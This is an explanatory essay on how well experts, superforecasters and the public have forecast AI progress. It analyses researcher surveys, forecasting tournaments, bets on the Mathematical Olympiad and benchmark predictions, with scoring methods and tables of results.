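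The question is still worth asking, because it turns a vague "far off" into a prediction that could soon be proved wrong. But a forecaster can be right to expect a long wait, and the event can still happen tomorrow. Another reader of the essay gave the example of rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 rolls, yet the chance of a 1 in the next two is nearly 10%. If breakthroughs come like this, an expert who expects one in twenty years should not be very confident that it won't happen in two.

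### Why the famous cases are a biased sample

Writers' preference for retelling failed predictions can badly distort the record. Suppose experts make 1,000 predictions and 100 of them fail. If writers retell half of the failures but only 2% of the successes, readers will meet 50 failures and 18 successes. They will think experts are wrong about three-quarters of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

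Predictions that machines will never do something add another bias. Events can prove such a prediction wrong but can never prove it right, so all the settled ones are wrong. Bar-Hillel's claim is one of these, while a similar claim about something machines still can't do remains unsettled, however foolish or wise it may be.

Reports of AI successes have a similar fault. Adamczewski and Bloom relate Tao's point that companies announce the problems their systems solve but usually not the ones they fail at, so outsiders can't work out a success rate. When OpenAI published ten solved problems in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success, but he didn't list them.

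A list made beforehand is more informative. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* reports that Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist, had ten problems he dreamed of seeing solved in his career, and that OpenAI's releases probably settled eight of them. Even here, journalists had a reason to choose him over a colleague whose problems were all still open.

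The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the Yang-Mills problem, told Mint's reporter in November 2026 that he thought a solution to the remaining half was "pretty far off". The solution to the first half built on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and Witten believes that nothing comparable exists for the second. If a proof appears, others will be able to check his reason against it, but he gave no date against which to score his prediction.

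## Surveys of AI researchers and of the public

Witten was just one physicist, chosen by a reporter, and he gave no date. Survey organisers can avoid both problems by asking hundreds of people the same question and having each give a year or a probability. Katja Grace leads the best-known series of such surveys. Her group, AI Impacts, questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the newest results in September 2026.

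### Who answers

Grace explains her methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her team writes to every author it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues, rather than choosing experts by reputation. It used two venues for the first two waves of the survey and has used six since 2023. The invitation is vague about the topic so that people who worry about AI are not much more likely than others to reply. The team pays respondents about $50.

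The newest wave received 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding those from people it had invited by mistake. The last two columns below give the year by which respondents as a group saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every occupation, better and more cheaply than people.

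| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Low response rates matter only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. In 2023 Grace's team found that researchers who were undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and that they expected machines to do every task earlier than others did. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. The leading AI companies also publish less at these venues than they used to, so the survey probably includes too few of their researchers.

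Each respondent sees a random selection of the questions, so fewer people answer each question than take the survey. In 2023 most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents. If the 2016 wave used similar shares, some of its forecast dates could come from fewer than 20 people.

### From answers to a date

Grace's team asks about timing in two ways and randomly assigns each respondent to one. Respondents given *fixed probabilities* name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. Those given *fixed years* estimate the chance of success within, for example, ten and twenty years.

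Asking for the chance of success by a fixed year usually produces a later date than asking when that chance will reach a given level, although the two methods should agree. Scott Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly*, in the magazine Asterisk, gives an example from 2016. Researchers asked for a 50% date for an image classification task chose about 2020, while those asked for the chance of success by 2026 said 50%. The six-year difference comes entirely from the form of the question. Nobody has shown which form is more accurate, so the survey team combines the answers to both.

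Fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves both require judgement, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out. Suppose a respondent gives chances of 5%, 10% and 20% for ten, twenty and forty years from now. She has never named a 50% date, so the curve has to supply it. The exponential curve

$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-0.0056\,t}$$

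comes within one percentage point of all three answers and reaches 50% after 124 years. A log-normal curve, which rises more slowly later on, fits them just as closely and reaches 50% after about 175 years. The analyst's choice of curve has moved her date by half a century. This matters most for distant milestones, where many people's answers stop well short of 50%.

### Twelve tasks in their expected order

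The 2016 wave also asked about 32 narrower tasks. The table lists 12 of them in the order researchers expected machines to achieve them, with the medians from 2022 and the year a machine succeeded, in Alexander's judgement. "Not yet" means not by 2023, when he was writing.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
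| Beat the best people at Angry Birds, a video game | 2020 | 2024 | not yet |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026–27 | 2022 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | not yet |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a person | 2022 | 2027 | not yet |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2023 | 2027 | not yet |
| Write a history essay for school | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
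| Write simple programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a bestselling novel | 2046 | 2032 | not yet |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | not yet |
| Prove a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | not yet |

Apart from the games, the 2016 order looks a lot like human projection. Nearly anyone can fold laundry, most pupils can write an essay, and very few people can prove a publishable theorem, so the researchers expected machines to manage these in that order. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that machines were slower than the researchers expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming.

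The biggest mistake in the forecasts became clear only later. If the AI disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 counts as a theorem worthy of a top journal, machines reached the last task in the table about forty years before the median forecast from 2016, while robots that do laundry were still at the demonstration stage.

The 2022 respondents did better here, since they had moved their forecasts 29 years earlier for the theorem and 24 years earlier for the Putnam contest. They had also moved their forecast for the novel from 2046 to 2032. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) reports that researchers in the 2023 wave expected AI to produce a bestselling novel or story in about seven years, and a convincing imitation of a new song by a particular artist in about four.

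### Scoring the dates

If a group's median forecasts are calibrated, machines have an even chance of achieving each task before its median date. With 32 independent tasks, we would expect them to achieve 16 by those dates, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{32 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}$, or about 2.8, so anything from 10 to 22 would be unsurprising. Since milestones tend to arrive together, even a well-calibrated group could fall outside that range.

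Alexander applied this idea to the 2016 wave and concluded that the researchers had got it "just right". He counted six tasks that machines achieved earlier than expected and six that came later or were overdue. He found that only one task, Angry Birds, fell outside the range of dates the researchers were 90% sure of. His table shows a slightly worse result than his text, with six early tasks and eight late ones, although three of the eight were late by a year or less.

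A count made partway through has a further problem. In 2023 a task with a median of 2026 could already have been early, but it could not yet have been late. The fairer test uses only tasks whose median date has passed. By the end of 2022 there were nine of these, and machines had achieved just one of them, poker, by its date. A calibrated group would do that badly only about 2% of the time:

$$\frac{1 + 9}{2^9} \approx 0.02$$

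The researchers were too optimistic about the tasks they expected soonest, which were mostly games and physical work, and probably too pessimistic about the next group, fifteen tasks with a median forecast of 2026. Machines had achieved six of these more than three years early.

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, reached a similar verdict to Alexander's by another method. He judged that the researchers had expected nine tasks by then and that machines had achieved ten. He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. They would have scored 0.26 if they had put every task 1.5 times as far away, and 0.27 if they had brought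 every task closer by the same factor. (Another version of Levermore's article gives 0.21, 0.26 and 0.29.)

The researchers therefore did somewhat better than guessing, and being more optimistic or more pessimistic across the board would not have helped. They had expected machines to achieve nine tasks, and machines achieved ten, but on Alexander's grading only four tasks were in both groups. The researchers had expected the other six achieved tasks in 2026. The totals were close because the researchers' optimism about games and laundry roughly cancelled out their pessimism about language.

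These scores also depend on who does the grading. The essay task required a high mark, and a commenter on a repost of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave a GPT-3.5 essay "a 5 - maybe a 6". AlphaStar reached StarCraft's top league in 2019, but Alexander did not count the StarCraft task as achieved because it required beating the best human players.

The forecasts from the 2016 wave will look worse if graders consider the size of each error as well as its direction. Alexander wrote that when the researchers were wrong, "they were only wrong by a little bit". That was fair in 2023, because only tasks with nearby dates could have been scored. When only direction is graded, a theorem that arrives forty years early counts as one early task out of 32, the same as a program that arrives a few months early. But the forty-year error would mislead anyone planning a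 career in mathematics far more.

More recent respondents made a similar mistake about mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes result 21 months later. If the prize committee accepts that proof or the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the median forecast will have been about 28 years too late.

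### Tasks that machines had already done

The 2022 survey repeated the 2016 questions word for word, including some about tasks that machines had already done. A program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 respondents expected machines to reach this level in 2027. They also expected machines to be able to write simple Python programs in 2025, although machines could already do this in 2021.

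Writing in 2023, Alexander counted nine tasks that came earlier than the 2022 medians and none that came later. None could have been late yet, because the earliest median was 2024. But eight of the nine came so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of arriving by then. If the respondents were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever arrive that early.

Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about a task that was already done, and so read the questions as asking for something harder. Alexander tested this explanation using ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about three months after the survey ended. Three judges decided that ChatGPT had achieved five tasks that no machine had managed when the researchers answered. The researchers had expected these to take between four and ten years. Misreading questions about tasks already done therefore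 can't explain all of their forecasting errors.

They were also poor at predicting the order in which machines would master the tasks. The correlation between the predicted and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2. They expected machines to master Angry Birds first.

### The change after ChatGPT

Grace's team calls the ability to do every task *high-level machine intelligence*. The median date for it moved by only about two years between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2059. Then it moved by about twelve years in little more than one, to 2047, and by another five to 2042 in the wave of December 2024. (Grace and colleagues call the 2023 result 13 years earlier than the one from 2022, which implies 2060 rather than Portfolio's 2059.)

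ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the second and third waves, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. The timing makes them the obvious cause. Researchers also said at the time that they were surprised. Planned Obsolescence quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, telling a US Senate committee that he and many others had not expected the "giant leap" made by systems like ChatGPT.

Before that, opinion had been fairly stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey of 296 researchers from late 2019, whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2060. Its organisers also resurveyed a small group of people who had answered in 2016. Their 50% date moved from 2062 to 2076, a change within the margin of error. GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model that impressed many specialists, had appeared in February 2019.

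The share of the twelve-year shift due to ChatGPT and GPT-4 depends on how far forecast dates would have moved without them. At the pace of 2016 to 2022, the dates would have moved by a few months, so nearly all twelve years would be due to the new models. At the pace of 2023 to 2024, they would have moved by about five years, so the models would account for the other seven. The second calculation may understate the models' effect, because some researchers probably took more than a year to absorb what they had seen.

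The people who answered also changed. Grace's team expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, and few researchers answer more than once (45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had taken part in 2016). If researchers who published at the four added venues already expected machines to master tasks sooner, the median forecast would have moved earlier even if nobody had changed their mind. AI Impacts says that answers about the risk of human extinction stayed similar after the expansion, but this is weak evidence that the forecast dates were unaffected. Researchers would have needed to question the same people before and after ChatGPT's release to measure how far it changed their minds.

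### Every task or every occupation

In the table of waves, the 2016 respondents put the date when machines can do every occupation 77 years after the date when they can do every task. The gap was 105 years in 2022 and still 56 years in December 2024. This is puzzling because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The date for every occupation should therefore be the same or earlier.

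The occupations question asks when machines "could be built" to do the work, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reads it as requiring economic deployment as well as ability. That reading would explain a delay, because companies and regulators can take decades to adopt a technology. Some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, although the wording gives them no reason to.

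The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents give dates for several particular jobs before they reach the occupations question, while the question about every task comes without examples. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon at work will have specific difficulties in mind, but someone asked about "every task" may choose a date that sounds sensible for AI progress in general.

Alexander thinks most respondents had no settled opinion and made up an answer on the spot, so small changes in wording had large effects. He compares this to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". Many of the researchers worked on computer vision or robot arms and may never have considered the question.

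A newspaper could truthfully report from the December 2024 survey either that researchers expect machines to match people at everything by 2042 or that they don't expect this until 2098. The change between surveys is more trustworthy than either headline date, because Grace's team kept the wording almost the same and both dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024.

Other surveys use different definitions of the goal, and their results vary even more. Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined it as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, a much less demanding standard than doing every task.

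### The reasons behind the answers

A survey records two researchers as agreeing if they give the same date, even if their reasons differ. One may answer 2040 because she thinks computers will be powerful enough by then, and another because he thinks robots need fifteen more years of data. If a robot suddenly learned to fold laundry from a few examples, he should move his date earlier, but she might not change hers.

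Many respondents seem not to have been reasoning about the particular task at all. In 2016, the median forecast was exactly ten years away for 15 of the 32 tasks. These included writing simple Python programs, winning a five-kilometre race on two legs and composing a Top 40 song, which have very little in common. In 2022, 16 medians were exactly five years away and six were exactly ten. People tend to answer in round numbers, which is enough to produce many of these identical medians, but it also means that the survey barely ranks the tasks in these large groups.

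Alexander suggests that respondents choose a number of years that conveys how hard a task seems, so five or ten years means "difficult but not impossible" whenever they are asked. Every median date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022 if all respondents did this, and none would have moved if they all kept to a fixed date. The typical median moved three years, about halfway between. On this account, the 2016 researchers did well partly by luck, because machines happened to become good at language roughly a "medium" number of years after 2016.

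Poker fits this explanation well. Respondents in 2016 expected machines to succeed at it in three years, and a new group in 2022 expected it to take five more, although machines had already succeeded by then.

Grace says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. She argues they are still worth collecting because governments make decisions that depend on guesses about AI anyway, and the guesses of many researchers are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

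### What the public expects

Pollsters usually ask the public whether AI will be good or bad rather than what it will be able to do. In a comparison published by the Pew Research Center in 2025, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. A person could give a negative answer because they expect AI to be useless or because they expect it to be very capable.

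Pew's questions about particular jobs come closer to measuring what people think AI can do. Large majorities of both the experts and the public expected AI to reduce the number of cashiers, but 62% of the experts expected it to reduce the number of truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. Most adults drive, but few had ridden in a driverless car. The experts were more likely to know how much such cars had improved since Levy and Murnane wrote about the left turn.

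When pollsters ask directly about AI's abilities, the public tends to expect slower progress than specialists do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the public's median forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters.

People expect AI to have large effects on work, even though they expect slow progress in software. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by Zvi, cites September 2026 polling by the American political analyst David Shor in which 80% of voters thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause widespread job losses within five to ten years. The figure may partly reflect the week in which he asked, since Shor also found that interest in AI had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, after a series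 of alarming news stories. Voters can also expect job losses without thinking that machines will do the work well, since employers may accept worse work at a lower price.

None of these polls asked people for their reasons. *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), by Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann, came closer, with four online studies with more than 1,400 participants and two larger field studies. It distinguished objective tasks, which involve measurable facts, from subjective ones, which depend on opinion or intuition. People trusted algorithms less with tasks that seemed subjective, such as giving dating advice, partly because they thought algorithms lacked the necessary abilities.

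When Castelo and colleagues then described the same task as one that benefits from measurement and data, participants became more willing to trust an algorithm with it. Making an algorithm seem more capable of humanlike emotion could also raise trust in it for subjective tasks. The study measured trust rather than forecasts, and the participants were judging the algorithms of 2019. But they seem to have relied on something close to Wei's rule about easily checked answers, which would have misled them about how well later language models write letters and give personal advice.

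## Forecasts scored against results

Grace's team pays the researchers it surveys the same amount however accurate their forecasts are, but organisers of forecasting contests try to reward accuracy. They publish a question and a rule for settling it, collect people's probabilities, and pay or rank the forecasters by how well they did once the result is known.

The reward should make honesty the best strategy. One way to do this is the logarithmic score, which gives a forecaster $\log p$ if she assigned probability $p$ to what happened. Suppose she believes that an event has probability $q$ but reports $p$. Her expected score is

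$$q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's expected score is highest when she reports the probability she actually believes ($p = q$), so she gains nothing by overstating or understating her confidence. When the question is about a quantity, such as the best score on a benchmark, she spreads her probability over the possible values. If she is calibrated, the result will be above her median half the time and above her 95th percentile one time in twenty.

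### Contests on mathematics and exam questions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would have on four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years. They competed for $5,000 per benchmark. In the first year their forecasts were too low on three benchmarks and too high on one:

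| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from mathematics contests) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. But the miss on MATH depended heavily on the deadline. A model called Minerva scored 50.3% on the day the question closed, and the best score before that was about 7%. If the question had closed a day earlier, the forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

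Forecasters can allow for jumps like this by spreading their probability widely. Hypermind's website limited how widely they could spread it, and prizes averaged only about $20 per person per question, so perhaps the forecasters didn't try very hard. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026, so weak incentives and the website's limit can't explain the whole surprise.

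Steinhardt then made his own forecasts. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can post predictions, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low, although they had a month longer to gather information. At one point their median was 72.5%, below the 74.2% that Steinhardt estimated would come from simply combining the strengths of two existing models.

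Steinhardt had published his reasons, so he could also check whether he had merely been lucky. For MATH, he had listed changes that might raise the score and guessed how much each would add. He put the actual gain at 18 percentage points and estimated afterwards where it had come from:

- 8 points from training a model on its own correct solutions, written out step by step
- 5 points from using a larger model
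- 4 points from a better balance between the model's size and the amount of training text
- 2 points from more training text
- minus 1 point from using less mathematical text in the last stage of training

He had thought of most of these but had forgotten that developers would use more text, and that a new model could be worse than the old one in some respects. His breakdown is a guess, because OpenAI had published few details of how it trained GPT-4, the model that produced both results.

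The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same two benchmarks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing, and could win prizes for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The institute's own summaries give different breakdowns of the 169 participants. Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar reports the reverse. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table has 88 superforecasters answering a single question. The same table shows that only about 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk.

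The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI systems then achieved:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

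If these figures are the probabilities that forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, an unbiased forecaster's should average about 50% over many questions, because progress would be faster than her median forecast half the time. The superforecasters averaged 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected much slower progress, but better language models were behind all four results, so the results are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

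The experts did better here, but over all 38 questions the institute could score, including those on weapons and energy, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts may also have been an unusual sample. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* cite dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. They also quote the institute's finding that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI. Experts who already expected fast progress may have been more likely to join and stay.

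Contests can also miss forecasts from some of the best-informed people. One reader of Steinhardt's results had taken part in both his contest and the institute's tournament, but skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In February 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work under its time limits. Christiano gave a gold medal a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky gave it 16% (Christiano 2022, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*). Christiano also gave a 4% probability to an AI solving the hardest problem, according to a copy of his forecast on a betting market's page for the same question, *Will an AI get gold on any International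 Math Olympiad*.

Christiano's first estimate for gold had been much lower. He raised it after looking up old problems and the scores needed for a medal. He noticed that two of the six problems are often nearly mechanical, that four correct solutions are sometimes enough for gold, and that machines would have four yearly attempts. He still expected the harder problems to stop them. He thought the ability to solve hard problems predicted gold medals well for people but poorly for machines, which might win in a year when the problems happened to suit them.

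Another reader of his post, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, added up the points a machine could score. Each problem is worth seven, and he thought existing methods could already solve most geometry problems, which would give 14 points in a year with two of them. A machine would then need to solve the easiest combinatorics problem, which he considered more likely than not by 2024, and one problem in algebra or number theory. This is better than judging how hard the whole Olympiad seems, because each part can be checked separately.

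Christiano proposed in advance how much credit the winner should get, using what amounts to a base-2 logarithmic score. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain $\log_2(0.16/0.08) = 1$ bit on Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain $\log_2(0.92/0.84)$, or about 0.13 bits. Christiano would need to win about eight such bets to make up for losing one.

AI systems reached silver-medal level in July 2024 and gold-medal level a year later. On the same scale, each forecaster's penalty is $-\log_2 p$:

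| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Tournament experts | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |

Yudkowsky did best of the four, but he too had thought a gold medal unlikely. The exact conditions of the bet and the tournament question may also have differed. Christiano had written beforehand that neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought very carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable for readers to change their minds very little, whoever won.

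Traders on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, at first gave much higher probabilities than any of these forecasters. One of Christiano's readers reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%. He thought the bet was a bargain but complained that his stake would be tied up for years. Markets on distant events generally have this weakness, because people who think a price is wrong can usually profit faster elsewhere.

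### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, and forecast where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Most had some experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so as a group they were far more bullish than the researchers in Grace's surveys. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

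| Benchmark | Best score beforehand | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real Python software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer screen) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the results. Those for Cybench were 20 points too low, and those for SWE-bench Verified were 7 points too high. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 equals human expert performance, and the final figure covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks.

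Measured against the corrected result, the OSWorld forecast was about 13 points too low. The forecasters had expected scores to rise by about 36 points, and they rose by 48. Epoch AI describes the forecast as fairly close, but it wrote this when it thought the result was 66.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters had expected scores to rise by 16 points, and they rose by 9.

The forecasters also put the chance that OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its own models at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These probabilities imply about one and a half increases, but OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, during the year. Three questions are too few to show a bias, and each result depended on OpenAI's judgement as well as on what its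 models could do.

### How the forecasters reasoned

A few dozen people in the AI Digest survey explained their answers, and many had projected an earlier trend forwards. Those whose RE-Bench forecasts were in the middle of the range relied on past rates of improvement, but their answers differed, apparently because they used different data. Others gave little explanation, and Epoch AI found that the lowest RE-Bench forecasts often came with remarks such as "this was a naive guess".

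On Cybench, many forecasters did not extrapolate the trend and instead wrote that the tasks were hard. Steinhardt had met the same attitude to the MATH benchmark, when someone told his group it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model. Even a correct judgement that a test is hard makes a poor forecast, because it doesn't indicate how fast scores will rise. The judgement may also come from people assuming that what is hard for them is hard for machines.

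People also tried to predict how AI companies would behave. Some expected companies to keep quiet about good Cybench scores, because skill at hacking would attract unwelcome attention, so they forecast lower published scores. Others expected companies to train their models specifically to do well on SWE-bench Verified, because model announcements often featured the score, so they forecast higher scores. Both arguments were sensible, but the Cybench forecasts were too low and the SWE-bench forecasts were too high. Forecasters who use such arguments also need to estimate how much the companies' behaviour will change the score.

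A few forecasters didn't check the limits of the scale and predicted RE-Bench scores above the highest possible score of about 1.82, which is the average of the maximum scores for its seven tasks. Forecasters also overlooked part of OpenAI's rule for raising its weapons rating. The rating would rise if a model either helped experts invent a new kind of threat or gave people with basic training meaningful help in making a known one. Many forecasters argued, probably correctly, that new threats were unlikely, but they didn't expect models to give useful help to beginners. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that second condition.

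In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters were 95% sure that the best MATH score in 2024 would be below 55%. Steinhardt thinks this was partly because they hadn't foreseen Minerva's result. Their forecasts were much higher in the final stage. Forecasters in the tournament could also learn from other people's mistakes, and one team's notes cited the results of Steinhardt's contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress".

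### A panel that answers every month

Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 it asked about the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

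The set of problems contains only 15 items, however, as a reader pointed out. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\frac13 \times \frac23}{15}} \approx 0.12$$

or 12 percentage points. The question also asks for the best score on any version of the set, so luck can only raise the answer. If many models each attempt several small sets, one of them will probably do better than its real ability would predict. The experts still expected too little, but they may have missed by less than "five years early" suggests.

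The panel's forecasts about time horizons were more alike in the short run than in the long run. In April and May 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest at that point was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Group | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Year in which it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
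| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes $\log_2(3.4/1.5)$, or about 1.2 doublings. Over a little more than eight months, that is one doubling every seven months, the long-run rate METR had measured for the 50% horizon. The experts' short-run forecast therefore looks like it continues the old trend, whether or not they calculated it that way. At the same rate, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027, so the experts' forecast of 2030 implies that they expected progress to slow down. The public's forecasts imply an even sharper slowdown, with one doubling in the rest of 2026 and less than one and a half in the following ten years.

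On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This was already above the public's end-of-year forecast and close to the other two groups' forecasts.

The panel's most criticised question is about what share of its members will pick slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match in 2030. Critics objected to the institute's early description of these shares as probabilities, and thought the slowest scenario assumed too much progress. It included AI that could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no separate option for people who expected much less progress than that. One of the researchers replied that "best matching" covers such a view, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario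 had already happened.

That reply shows another problem with the question. If panellists disagree about whether AI can already do what the scenario describes, two of them may give the same answer while expecting very different futures. In 2030 their votes will depend on how they read the scenarios as well as on what machines can do. The benchmark questions are narrower but much easier to settle.

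### Whether forecasters underestimate everything

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, commissioned a wider set of 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, with prize money for accurate forecasts. The questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, the number of research papers and economic measures such as the value of technology companies. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

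He looked at where each result fell in the combined forecast. If forecasters have no bias, results should fall evenly across the percentiles. He found no evidence of bias over all the questions together, but errors in different categories had roughly cancelled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and in the number of papers. Their forecasts of economic measures were slightly too high, but chance could explain the difference.

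When forecasters were too optimistic, they were often far too optimistic. When a result falls below a calibrated forecaster's median, it should be four times as likely to fall between her 10th and 50th percentiles as below her 10th. In this tournament, such results fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th.

Prieto doubts that all of these questions measured AI progress. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes lack the chips that AI needs. The number of new papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most questions were also settled before ChatGPT appeared or shortly after. The forecasters were not very accurate. On Metaculus's version of the logarithmic score, someone who spreads probability evenly over the permitted range gets zero. These forecasts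 averaged 0.7, compared with about 2.2 for all such questions on the site.

The 2022 tournament gives better evidence that people don't underestimate every technology. Its forecasters expected too much of green energy:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
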